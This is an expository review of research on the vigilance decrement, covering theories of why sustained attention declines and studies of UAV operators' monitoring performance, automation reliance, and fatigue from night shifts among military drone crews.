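Robert Kurzban and colleagues offered a more explicit reason in 2013. Attending to a display takes up mental capacity that could be used for something else, such as planning the weekend. The value of that other use is the opportunity cost of staying on task. On this account, people keep weighing the cost against the benefits of the task, often unconsciously, and shift their attention when the cost becomes greater. Their attention would therefore soon leave a screen on which almost nothing happens.

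According to *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality*, people often report that a task feels more effortful as time passes, but in some studies they report putting less effort into it. Both can be true if the feeling of effort is a sign that the task isn't worth what it demands.

The opportunity-cost account implies that rewards should reduce the decline, but the results are mixed. According to *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, steady rewards improved performance throughout without slowing the decline, while the prospect of a future reward could slow it. Perhaps steady payments become less motivating as the session goes on because less remains to be earned. Hemmerich and colleagues mention another study in which rewards during a watch helped only briefly.

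*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites the study by Schwartzman and colleagues as evidence that greater motivation limits the decline, which goes somewhat beyond the data. The researchers asked students afterward how motivated they had been, but did not try to motivate them. Students who gave high ratings had shown a smaller increase in mind wandering and steadier response times, but no significantly smaller loss of accuracy. The wartime radar observers are also a problem for the theory, because their detection declined despite strong reasons to keep watching. Kurzban's account can explain this only if a remote chance of a very important signal counts for little from one minute to the next.

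*Divergent response-time patterns in vigilance decrement tasks* (Rubinstein, 2020) develops a related theory to explain why people slow down over time in some monitoring tasks but speed up in others. In most vigilance experiments, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly as time passes. In industrial inspection and X-ray screening, they also detect fewer targets, but they respond faster. Three experiments ruled out two obvious explanations for the difference, that inspection involves searching an image and that inspectors often work at their own pace. The difference came mainly from how people had to respond to the presence and absence of a signal.

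Rubinstein concluded that the attention system disengages from work that brings little reward, by whatever means are available, a process he called dynamic allocation. An inspector who has to answer "clear" or "not clear" for every image can save effort by searching briefly and answering "clear". An observer who responds only to signals can't do this and presumably saves effort by watching less closely, which slows the responses they still make.

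*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among working baggage screeners. As sessions of up to an hour went on, screeners spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Their hit rate held steady at low and average task loads but fell at high loads. However, the study defined load as the number of images analyzed per minute, so screeners who chose to hurry also raised their measured load. This makes it hard to tell whether a heavy workload or the screeners' own haste caused the misses.

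### Falling expectation of signals

Signal detection theory can show that the criterion has risen, but not why. In 1955 Deese proposed that observers continually average what has happened so far to predict what comes next. After a long stretch without signals, they are more likely to judge a doubtful flicker harmless. Craig later made the idea more exact by proposing that observers adjust their reports until they make about as many as there are signals, which psychologists call probability matching. In the studies Craig reviewed, observers reported too many signals at first, so matching would lead them to make fewer reports and miss some signals they would otherwise have detected.

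If changing expectations cause the decline, the criterion should shift more when signals are rarer. In the disk experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, the share of displays containing a signal ranged from 2 to 36 percent. The criterion became stricter with time on task, and more so when signals were rare. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports a decline even with fairly frequent targets. Fifty-six people watched a stream of images in which the targets, 10, 15 or 20 percent of the total, stayed on the screen longer than the rest. Hits fell and the criterion rose, as Deese's account predicts. But d′ also fell, which a change in expectation alone should not cause.

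The benefit of breaks is harder for this theory to explain. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest, but a rest should not make anyone forget how rare signals are. The theory also predicts that experienced observers will show little decline, because they should start each watch with accurate expectations. And people slow down with time on task even when they have to respond to every stimulus and no signal is rare. Falling expectation explains part of the criterion shift well, especially in people new to a task, but it doesn't explain lapses.

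### Where the predictions differ

The theories are loose enough that some entries in this table are inferences from their general logic.

| Explanation | Items come faster | Observers get rewards or feedback | The end is in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Steeper decline | Better performance overall, but an equal decline | No recovery without rest |
| Mindlessness | Unclear: there is more to do, but also more repetition | Smaller decline | Possible recovery |
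| Resource control | Unclear: there is less time for other thoughts, but control may be harder to keep up | Smaller decline | Possible recovery |
| Opportunity cost and dynamic allocation | Steeper decline or hastier answers | Smaller decline | Recovery, if finishing well seems worthwhile |
| Falling expectation | Little change if the share of signals stays the same | Little effect from rewards, but feedback may correct expectations | No change |

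Presenting items faster is a poor way to test depletion against opportunity cost. A faster task uses more resources and leaves less capacity for anything else, so both theories predict a steeper decline. Neither theory explains why event rate had opposite effects in different kinds of task in the 1995 meta-analysis.

Jane Mackworth offered a different explanation for the effect of speed in the late 1960s. She suggested that the brain habituates, responding less and less to a repeated event. In 1970 Jerison compared the size of the brain's electrical responses to sounds with how often observers detected visual signals near the end of an 80-minute watch. Both increased with the time between stimuli. The measurements came from different laboratories and involved different senses, so the resemblance is only suggestive. Michael Posner proposed two mechanisms in 1975, with fast streams of events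 making the brain less responsive to those events and anything resembling them, and slow streams lowering alertness in general.

Feedback is a better test of whether resources run out, because telling people how well they are doing might make them try harder but should not refill the supply. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) tested this with a nine-minute task. A character flashed for 40 milliseconds about once a second, and participants pressed a key if it was a zero but not if it was a D or a backward D. All 595 students had a ten-second break after each of five blocks, and half of them also saw their accuracy score during the break.

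Sensitivity fell clearly between the first and last blocks in students without feedback (effect size 0.60) and hardly changed in those who received it. Part of the difference came from a jump in performance after the first feedback message. From the second block onward, sensitivity fell in both groups, but the effect was about half as large with feedback (0.27 compared with 0.50). In a second experiment, with 99 students and a task twice as long, the effect sizes were 0.40 with feedback and 1.09 without.

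In the third experiment, the researchers found no benefit from feedback among 281 students at a more selective university, who scored much higher on reasoning tests. When the researchers combined the data, they found that feedback had helped mainly the students with low scores, perhaps because the others already kept track of their own performance. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and the universities may have differed in other ways.

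Two large effects and one failure still count against the simplest version of depletion. Both groups had the same breaks, so extra rest can't explain why feedback helped. Defenders of depletion can reply that performance suffers only once resources fall below a certain level, and that feedback motivates people to use enough of what remains. The experiments lasted no more than 18 minutes, so they can't rule out depletion over several hours. They also don't clearly support motivation as the cause, since students in the third experiment reported losing motivation at about the same rate with and without feedback.

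We have less evidence about how people perform when they know a task is almost over, partly because some experimenters keep participants from knowing the time. In the study by Grier and colleagues, participants gave up their watches and phones and knew only that the task would last no more than 90 minutes. But performance recovered late in one simulation of multi-UAV control, which is hard to explain if attention depends on a supply that only rest can refill.

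### Why one explanation may not be enough

Warm wrote in 1977 that most theories of vigilance could explain some of the data but not all, and that they were not mutually exclusive. Broadbent had reached much the same view several years earlier. *The vigilance decrement* supports both views, and Lupiáñez and colleagues likewise attribute the decline to a combination of motivation, mind wandering, attentional control and the limits of the brain.

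Theories of why attention fails explain different parts of the decline. Learning that signals are rare would raise an observer's criterion for reporting one. Mind wandering would cause lapses, and habituation could reduce sensitivity. All three could happen in the same observer during the same hour.

There may also be more than one kind of vigilance. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish the ability to detect rare signals from the ability to keep reacting quickly when every stimulus needs the same response. Caffeine, exercise and electrical brain stimulation affect the two differently, so a theory that explains slowing reactions may not explain missed signals.

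Studies of other species suggest that part of the mechanism is basic. In a comparison described in *The vigilance decrement*, jumping spiders' detection rate fell from 57 to 40 percent over about 12 minutes, while humans' fell from about 80 to 70 percent. Caffeine reduced the spiders' decline, and stimulants reversed a decline in rats. Habituation or falling arousal seems a more natural explanation for a spider than mind-wandering, although an animal could also benefit from shifting attention away from something unrewarding.

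The familiar curve is an average over many observers, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals often don't follow it. One person may hold steady and then lapse badly, while another declines from the start. Their average could look like gradual depletion even if neither person had depleted a resource.

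## How well do UAV operators keep watch during a long mission?

UAV missions can last much longer than the classic vigilance experiments. *Moving Vigilance Out Of The Laboratory*, a paper on training UAV operators, reports that some missions exceed 12 hours and argues that researchers have badly neglected tasks that resemble real operations. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of half an hour to four hours. Performance usually declined during these simulations, but the decline began at very different times, and some measures hardly changed.

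### Acting on a warning

Gunn and colleagues (2005) asked observers to look for targets in a simulated UAV mission while a display warned them of enemy threats. The observers detected fewer of the warnings as the 32.4-minute task went on. This decline is the usual laboratory result, found here in a more realistic setting, but the observers rated the workload unexpectedly low.

Parsons and colleagues followed this up in *Detection-Action Linkage in Vigilance* (2007). Some observers could destroy a threat with the mouse after detecting it, while others could only report it. Those who could act detected more threats and felt less stress, and one of the researchers later wrote that this group's vigilance decrement had disappeared. The earlier low workload ratings did not recur.

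It isn't clear why acting helped. It may have made the task more interesting or given observers a better reason to report a doubtful signal. Either way, the benefit may be hard to reproduce on a real mission, where there is nothing to act on for most of the watch. A sensor operator who sees a man leave a house can follow him with the camera but usually can't resolve the situation with a click.

### Two hours with four drones

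At the University of Central Florida, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. Software flew the drones, and something needed the student's attention about twice a minute. The two top-priority tasks came up 60 times each. In the easier one, the student counted the green diamonds among 19 to 26 green shapes laid over a map. In the harder one, the student told enemy tanks from friendly ones in a photograph of several tanks, using slight differences in proportions and gun length. Between these tasks, students watched for unidentified aircraft and warning lights, listened for radio call signs and answered chat messages.

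The software recommended an answer for each of the two main tasks. It highlighted a number of diamonds, or marked certain tanks as targets, and the student confirmed or changed its recommendation. The recommendations were right 60 percent of the time for 64 students and 86.7 percent of the time for the other 67. The researchers chose these levels because an earlier review of 20 studies had found that automation less than about 70 percent reliable was worse than none.

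The table shows how accuracy changed from the first 15 minutes. The figures are effect sizes, and negative numbers mean worse performance. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Minutes | Tanks, 60% reliable | Tanks, 86.7% reliable | Diamonds, 60% reliable | Diamonds, 86.7% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.29 | −0.79 | −0.95 | −0.49 |
| 30–45 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.37 |
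| 45–60 | −0.62 | −0.09 | −1.05 | −0.81 |
| 60–75 | −0.53 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| 75–90 | −1.04 | −1.02 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 90–105 | −1.99 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| 105–120 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

With unreliable software, accuracy on the tanks held for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and returned to its starting level in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, the sustained dip was shorter, lasting from about minute 60 to minute 90. Accuracy on the diamonds was unsteady in the first hour but mostly recovered in the second.

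The researchers interpreted the tank results as a late vigilance decrement followed by a burst of effort at the end. Students could see on the map how far the drones still had to go, so they could probably tell when the session was nearly over. The decline began much later than in most laboratory vigilance tasks.

Some of the ups and downs may not have been caused by fatigue. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so one extra mistake lowered a student's score by 11 to 14 percentage points. Both groups did badly on the diamonds at 15–30 and 45–60 minutes and better in between, which looks more like a difference between batches of images than a temporary loss of attention. The researchers also acknowledged that the software's reliability varied somewhat between periods. The strongest evidence that performance on the tanks really declined is that the drop lasted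 an hour in one group, but exactly when it began is uncertain.

The students became less engaged. Their ratings of energy, motivation and alertness fell, with an effect size of 1.31, but they felt no more distressed than before and rated the workload at about 36 out of 100. This fits passive fatigue better than exhaustion from hard work. After 45 minutes they also let more images expire without looking at them. Letting an image expire is more like missing a signal than misjudging a tank is, because the student never judges the image.

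Personality did not predict performance. Operators who were more distressed after the session tended to let more images expire, and to be less accurate on the tanks when the software was unreliable.

### Relying less on the software

On the tank task, students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as time went on, particularly when the software was only 60 percent reliable. On the diamond task there was no clear trend. The researchers had expected tired students to accept recommendations more often, because accepting them without checking saves effort.

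At first, students in both groups agreed with the software more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end they agreed too rarely. The researchers suggested that assessing the advice had become an extra task, so tired students stopped doing it and judged the tanks on their own. If so, saving that effort could have made them less accurate, at least when the advice was good.

But the researchers measured reliance by how often a student's answer matched the recommendation, which can be misleading. Suppose a student ignores the software and judges 80 percent of the tank images correctly. The student will still agree with the software, which is 86.7 percent reliable, on 72 percent of the images, because both are often right. If the student's own accuracy falls to 70 percent, agreement falls to 65 percent, although the student relies on the software no less than before.

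This loss of accuracy can't explain much of the steeper fall in the other group. With software that is right 60 percent of the time, it would reduce agreement only from 56 to 54 percent. Those students probably did learn to disregard the advice, which may have been sensible, since it was so often wrong. We would also expect a competent person who ignored such software altogether to agree with it slightly less than 60 percent of the time.

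The result shows that people don't always become more likely to accept a machine's recommendations the longer they work. But the students had to answer every recommendation and saw plenty of mistakes. An operator who watches a system that almost never fails has much less reason to become suspicious.

### The Army's four-hour missions

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, tested 22 US Army soldiers, none of them UAV operators, in a crew simulator for two military drones, the Gray Eagle and the Shadow. The soldiers watched a map on a tablet and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. Each session consisted of two hours with 4 events a minute and two hours with 19 events a minute, separated by a 15-minute break. The researchers chose this design partly to test whether it is harder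 to keep watch during a quiet mission than a busy one.

In the first session, soldiers' accuracy seemed to decline only at the slower pace. At that pace, they answered about 92 percent of events correctly in the first 15 minutes, 88 percent in the next 15, and roughly 80 percent for the remaining hour and a half. At the faster pace, accuracy averaged about 91 percent and did not change significantly. Across both conditions combined, the average response time rose from 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes to 1.21 in the next 15 and 1.28 by 45 minutes, then leveled off.

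The statistical evidence that accuracy falls at the slower pace is weak, although an operator who gets a fifth of events wrong after half an hour would be a serious concern. An analysis of the slower and faster conditions together found no significant effect on accuracy. When the researchers analyzed each condition separately, the decline at the slower pace only just reached significance. In a second session on another day, accuracy at the faster pace also fell after the first 15 minutes. The claim that only quiet missions reduce accuracy therefore needs a larger test. The report is also inconsistent about response speed, because the text describes soldiers as responding more slowly at the slower pace but the averages show the opposite.

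The study is weaker evidence about a four-hour watch than its length suggests. The break divided each session into two watches, and presumably half the soldiers had the quiet condition first and half had it second, so averages for that condition mix the first two hours of the mission with the last two. A sound also prompted soldiers to rate their workload every two minutes. Most gave the same rating repeatedly, and the researchers discarded these ratings, but the sound may still have interrupted some lapses in attention. A real mission would not have such regular interruptions.

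In the second session, Kelley and colleagues tested two countermeasures. One group continuously steered the drone's camera toward a target while watching the map. Another wore a visor that shone blue-green light into their eyes for five minutes before the mission and again during the break. A control group had neither.

The study didn't show that either countermeasure helped. At the slower pace, accuracy in the light group seemed to fall during the first hour and rise during the second, while the camera group improved in the last 15 minutes. But none of the individual comparisons was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Two of the three groups had only five soldiers, the third had ten, and data from two soldiers were unusable. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a useful effect of extra work or bright light.

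### Boredom and distraction

The Florida students and the soldiers had a steady supply of events, but real surveillance can be much emptier. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, quotes an interview in which a Predator pilot described "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out".

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants spent almost half the time distracted, and their ability to keep their attention on the task declined. Even so, their reaction times to the system's prompts generally decreased,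 which practice could explain.

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) appears to describe the same experiment in much more detail, so the two works should not count as independent evidence. The 30 participants with complete data each supervised four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. About 43 percent had military experience. There were only four targets, and one became available to find at the start of each hour. The vehicles took nearly an hour to cross the map.

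Participants worked in groups of three in one room, with food, magazines, the internet and their own phones and books. Cameras recorded them, and the researchers classified their behavior from the video:

| Attention | What the participant was doing | Average share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Only watching or using the mission display | 34% |
| Divided | Watching the display while eating, stretching, chatting or playing a game on it | 22% |
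| Distracted | Not looking at the display | 44% |

Reading, homework, email and phones accounted for most of the distraction. One person slept for nearly half an hour. Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then leveled off.

Video shows where someone is looking but not whether they miss a signal, so this decline may not be a vigilance decrement. Hart measured performance separately, by how many targets people found and destroyed and how quickly. People who paid more directed attention tended to score higher, but the correlation of 0.37 fell just short of significance.

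The two best performers used different strategies. The winner, a 19-year-old student, watched the display with full attention for 75 percent of the time and was distracted for 12 percent. The runner-up was distracted for 37 percent, largely because of a political debate with another participant that lasted about two hours. He returned to his mission every 86 seconds on average during the debate and finished with almost the same score. His opponent in the debate seldom returned to her display, turning to a project on her laptop when he checked his, and was not among the best performers.

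Cummings and colleagues concluded that operators can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. That seems right for this simulation, where targets remained available for a long time and a one-minute delay usually made little difference. The same strategy would be poor for watching a house if the only important event is a person crossing the yard in 20 seconds, because an operator who glances at the display every minute and a half could miss it.

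The mission also required participants to use the controls for an average of 1.9 percent of the time, but they used them for 11.4 percent, whether the system prompted them every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants who used the controls more found and destroyed targets faster, but the automated system then tracked targets less well, probably because these participants kept interrupting its plans.

### Reminders to pay attention

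Frequent switching may have helped the runner-up, so Mkrtchyan and colleagues used the same simulation to test whether a machine could prompt others to do it. Nine MIT students each completed two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. The chimes sounded like a doorbell and played through headphones, with the number rising and falling over time.

The chimes did not significantly change attention or performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some students found these reminders to pay attention confusing because they sounded when the students were already using the display. The most distracted student also scored lower with the chimes, though practice may explain the difference because he had them in his first session. His score was above the group average with the chimes and below it without them. The researchers thought the chimes had helped him, but one student's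 results can't show that.

The nine students were distracted 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in the earlier experiment, although they had similar amusements. They scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom and received $400 for two sessions, whereas the earlier participants received $125 for one. Both experiments also offered a $250 gift card to the best performer. Average distraction on quiet UAV missions can clearly be much lower than 44 percent, but with only nine students, it is impossible to say whether temperament, pay or something else made the difference.

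Long waits can slow people down even when they remain at the display. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. They had to notice significant changes in the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading or flaps and judge whether each followed a given rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. People responded more slowly after longer waits and moved their eyes around the display less. The analysis accounted for time on task separately, so the effect of waiting wasn't just due to long waits happening late in the session. A pilot who monitors a drone in transit does similar work with much longer gaps, though the study didn't simulate a UAV mission.

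### Why the decline starts at different times

The soldiers lost accuracy within half an hour, while the Florida students judged tanks about equally well for 45 minutes. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, since the students' accuracy fell for longer on the tanks, which looked very much alike, than on the easily recognized diamonds. But it can't explain all of it, because the soldiers' symbols were not obviously harder to distinguish than the tanks.

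A more important difference may be how much a brief lapse affects performance. The Florida software held each new tank image in a queue for up to 20 seconds, and each diamond image for up to 30, until the student opened it. A student could daydream for ten seconds and still judge the image properly. For the same reason, the MIT participants could be away from the display for long periods and still find their targets. Someone who must notice a small change on a map or in live video could miss it during even a brief lapse. Operators may lapse just as often in all of these tasks but make more mistakes in some of them.

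Variety could also delay the decline. The Florida students kept switching between images, lights, sounds and messages, which might have let one kind of attention recover while another was in use, or made the session less dull. But variety doesn't reliably prevent a decline. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tested 123 students who followed a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to signals in a second task. Some measures declined within the 12-minute session, and when they began to decline depended on the measure and on how quickly the signals came.

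Rann and Almor also point out that practice can hide or delay a vigilance decrement. The Florida students trained for about an hour before their watch, while the soldiers trained for ten minutes. Because the students had already learned the task, they had less room to improve during the watch, which should have made a decline easier to see. But their training may also have made the task less demanding.

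Both the Army and the Florida researchers averaged performance over 15-minute periods and compared later periods with the first. If much of the decline occurs within the first period, as in classic laboratory watches, this comparison misses it. The Florida results show only that students judged the tanks about as accurately after 40 minutes as they had over the first 15. The students could still have been less alert by then than they were after one minute.

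Finally, the studies measured performance differently. Accuracy can remain steady while response times slow, as may have happened among the soldiers in the busy condition, or while operators leave more images unexamined. A drop in the percentage of correct answers could come from a lower hit rate or a higher false alarm rate. None of the simulations therefore establishes whether UAV operators lose sensitivity, adopt a stricter criterion or lapse more often.

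### Supervising larger fleets

Recent studies of UAV supervision have often examined how many vehicles one person can manage. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones on a three-dimensional mixed-reality map. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked the pilots about the mission, distinguishing between perceiving what was happening, understanding what it meant and predicting what would happen next.

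| Average score (maximum 1) | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Comprehension | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Projection | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Pilots with larger fleets were better at reporting what was happening but worse at understanding what it meant. For example, a supervisor might know the position of every drone but not realize that two of them are about to leave part of the area uninspected. Each drone also completed less inspection work in the largest fleet. Scores varied widely between pilots, and the improvement in reporting is puzzling, so the decline in understanding deserves more weight than the exact figures.

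These results concern overload, not time on task. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) also concerns overload. In its experiment, one drone vanishes from a moving swarm and the observer has to report its color. Each clip lasts seven seconds, so the experiment can show how many drones a person can track at once, but not how well they would track them after three hours.

The two problems could easily occur on the same mission. The supervisor of a highly automated fleet might have almost nothing to do for two hours, disengage, and then have to understand a complicated situation quickly when several things go wrong at once. Neither an experiment with 15 drones and frequent events nor a quiet mission with four drones can show how well people do this.

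### From simulations to real missions

Students may be worse at UAV work than trained operators, or better at sustaining attention during a single, unfamiliar session. The Florida students averaged about 20 years old and took part for class credit. They had no career at stake, but they also hadn't just spent three weeks watching the same road. Military experience may help, since six of the eight best performers in Hart's experiment had it, but eight people are too few to support a rule for selecting operators.

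Which skills help may also depend on the mission. According to Kelley and colleagues, Lin (2017) found that men tended to do better than women in a busy one-hour UAV simulation, but that this depended on experience with action video games. In Hart's quiet mission, people who often played video games were worse at destroying hostile targets, which Hart suggested was because they were used to more stimulation. A test that selects people who handle a crowded display well could therefore pick the wrong people for a slow mission.

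The Florida students may have recovered because they knew the end was near, and Hart's participants could see on a timeline when only half an hour remained. Real crews usually know when their relief is due, so a similar recovery is plausible, but they don't know when the important event will happen. A burst of effort in the last 15 minutes doesn't help if the person they are watching left the house an hour earlier, and an average over the whole mission would hide the earlier drop in performance.

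Data from real missions could resolve some of this, but they are scarce. Nobody knows how many significant events the crew failed to notice unless someone reviews the video afterward or the failure has visible consequences.

Accident records are weak evidence of how well operators keep watch during a long mission. *Moving Vigilance Out Of The Laboratory* cites a finding that 60.2 percent of UAV mishaps were attributed to operator error. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2014 investigation of more than 400 US military drone accidents and other mishaps that identified inattention as a leading contributor. These figures are good reason to take the problem seriously, but operator error includes wrong decisions and clumsy control as well as missed signals, and an operator can be inattentive in the first minute of a watch. To connect accidents with the vigilance decrement, investigators would need to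 know how long each operator had been on watch and compare accident rates early and late in a watch, allowing for the greater risk of takeoffs and landings than of level flight.

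## How do night work and long hours affect UAV crews?

The simulations of UAV missions lasted four hours at most. Real crews work shifts of eight or twelve hours, often at night and for several days in a row, so an operator may be tired before a watch begins. Studies of US military crews show that many feel exhausted and that their reactions slow over a shift. Researchers still don't know how many more events a tired crew misses on a real mission.

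### Time awake and the body clock

Sleep researchers often explain daily changes in alertness with the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély published in 1982. Process S is a pressure to sleep that builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. Process C is the body clock, a rhythm of about 24 hours that does not depend on how long the person has been awake.

*The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) describes the experiment that led to the model. Borbély and a colleague kept rats awake for 24 hours and then let them sleep at the time of day when rats normally become active. Slow brain waves, a sign of deep sleep, increased immediately and again 12 hours later, when the rats' usual rest period began. The first increase made up for lost sleep, and the delay before the second suggested that the body clock was also involved. Researchers in Zurich later destroyed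 the body clock in some animals and found that they still slept more deeply after losing sleep.

The 1984 version of the model can be written with sleep pressure on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pressure starts at S₀, then after t hours it is:

Awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

Asleep: S = S₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

Two hypothetical operators normally sleep for eight hours and wake with a sleep pressure of 0.09. One gets up at 5:30 a.m. and works from 6:30 a.m. to 3 p.m., while sleep pressure rises from 0.14 to 0.46. The other gets up at 8 a.m., doesn't nap, and works from 10:30 p.m. to 7 a.m. This operator's sleep pressure is 0.59 when the night shift starts, already higher than the first operator's at the end of the day shift, and reaches 0.74 by 7 a.m.

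The circadian clock makes night shifts even harder. During the day, its drive for wakefulness counters rising sleep pressure, as *Development of the circadian system in early life* explains. At night, the clock promotes sleep instead. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reports that the drive for wakefulness is strongest in the evening, later than the original model assumed. Night operators therefore lose this drive just as their sleep pressure is getting high.

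Dijk also found that the two processes interact rather than simply adding together, and estimates of how quickly sleep relieves the pressure differ by a factor of about two. The model is probably more useful for comparing schedules than for predicting how alert a particular operator will be.

These effects differ from a vigilance decrement, which can appear within minutes. Mackworth's observers recovered from theirs after half an hour's rest, whereas in the two-process model only sleep lowers the pressure to sleep. But time on task, time awake and time of day all advance together during an ordinary shift, so comparing an operator's performance before and after the shift can't by itself show which of the three caused a decline.

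### The Psychomotor Vigilance Task

The usual test of sleepiness is the Psychomotor Vigilance Task (PVT). For ten minutes, a person watches a small box in which a millisecond counter starts at unpredictable moments, a few seconds apart. The person presses a button as quickly as possible to stop it. Researchers record the average reaction time, the fastest and slowest responses, and the number of lapses.

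A PVT lapse is a response that takes longer than 500 milliseconds. It is not necessarily a lapse of attention in the earlier sense, because someone who takes 600 milliseconds has still responded. A very long delay is more likely to be one. According to *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent*, when a response takes more than three seconds, there is a 95 percent chance that the person's eyes are closed.

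Lapse counts from different versions of the test are not comparable because the thresholds for a lapse differ. *Differential effects of caffeine, acute aerobic exercise, and placebo on mental fatigue* uses a threshold of 400 milliseconds for a five-minute version and cites 355 milliseconds for a three-minute one.

The PVT is sensitive to lost sleep, but it poorly represents surveillance because its signal is obvious, comes every few seconds, and needs no interpretation. A slow score shows that someone is less ready to react, but not whether they would miss a man crossing a yard after three uneventful hours of watching.

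### Tests before and after a shift

*Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) tested 28 people (12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence staff) who worked on missions of the Predator, an armed surveillance drone. Their unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, supported the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and had been operating around the clock for more than 1,000 days. Day, evening and night shifts each lasted eight and a half hours. Everyone took the PVT and a mental arithmetic test before and after a shift, and the pilots also flew a simulated maneuver.

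| Measure | Change over the shift |
|---|---|
| PVT, average reaction time | 10.9% slower |
| PVT, fastest tenth of responses | 7.1% slower |
| PVT, slowest tenth of responses | 17.8% slower |
| PVT, number of lapses | No significant change |
| Arithmetic, correct answers per minute | 5.1% fewer |
| Simulator, error in airspeed | 185% larger |
| Simulator, error in altitude | 16% smaller |
| Simulator, error in heading | No significant change |

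The slowing was real but small. For someone who normally reacts in a quarter of a second, 10.9 percent adds less than 30 milliseconds, which would hardly matter to an operator watching a house. Average reaction time slowed most on the night shift, as expected from the two-process model, although only 11 people worked that shift.

Lapses did not increase significantly over the shift, and even the fastest responses became slower, which suggests a more general slowing. The results therefore don't support the explanation in the report's discussion, which attributes the slowing to more frequent lapses. *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control* (Tvaryanas, 2006) repeats that explanation. The evening shift finished with fewer lapses than the other two, but this difference between shifts doesn't show that lapses increased during a shift.

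The airspeed result looks much more serious. Thompson and colleagues note that the Predator's display shows how fast altitude and heading are changing but not how fast airspeed is changing, so pilots must work that out themselves. Tiredness may have hurt the part of the maneuver that took the most thought, while practice improved altitude control. This explanation is plausible, and airspeed matters a great deal during landing, but the evidence comes from at most a dozen pilots and one 90-second maneuver.

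An earlier Army study by Barnes and Matz, which both reports cite, came closer to measuring surveillance. It compared flights of eight to ten hours with three-hour flights. At night, crews on the longer flights were worse at detecting and recognizing targets and reacted more slowly, while crews on the shorter flights showed no such decline. Night work may therefore do more harm when combined with long hours.

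Tiredness can also accumulate over weeks. *Cognitive Performance Analysis of Deployed US Army Unmanned Aerial Surveillance Operators*, a 2020 student poster by Werner, Lawrence and McConnell, followed nine soldiers through a 90-day deployment. Before day 50, most had become worse at memory, target identification and spatial tasks. Their scores on an attention task hardly changed. They were still learning the multitasking test, so practice could have hidden a decline.

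The soldiers slept at least eight hours on only 19 percent of the days with data, and five of the nine slept less and less up to day 50. But almost a third of the sleep data was missing, and the study had no comparison group of soldiers who stayed at home. Heat, stress or boredom with the tests could also have lowered the scores. The poster's results justify a larger study, but they don't establish day 50 as a limit.

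### Reported fatigue and a new shift schedule

Thompson and colleagues compared the Predator crews with 44 people who served on the AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crews also deploy often and for long periods. On questionnaires, the Predator crews reported more fatigue and emotional exhaustion, and 54 percent had symptoms that might qualify as shift work sleep disorder, compared with 7 percent of the AWACS group. Yet before their shifts, the Predator crews did about as well on the PVT and the arithmetic test as rested pilots from other studies.

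Both findings can be right, because people can be worn out by months of shift work and still concentrate for a ten-minute timed test. Such a short test may miss problems that appear in the sixth hour of a quiet mission, and a questionnaire can't show whether those problems lead to missed events.

About 92 percent of pilots and 62 percent of sensor operators also rated their work as at least moderately boring. On one of the two boredom scales, people who were more bored had slower reactions both before and after the shift, with correlations of about 0.4. Their reactions did not slow down more than other people's during the shift, so boredom doesn't explain the change.

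After the study, the squadron changed its schedule. Pilots had rotated between day, evening and night shifts every week or two, and sensor operators every three months. Under the new schedule, everyone rotated monthly and worked six days followed by three days off. About a year later, Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 37 pilots and 29 sensor operators for *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (2008). A journal version appeared as *Fatigue in pilots of remotely piloted aircraft before and after shift work* (2009).

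Reported fatigue had not fallen. Respondents slept an average of 6.4 hours a day, and nearly half had sleepiness scores high enough to raise concerns about their work. About 41 percent thought they had a moderate or high chance of dozing off in the control station during a boring period.

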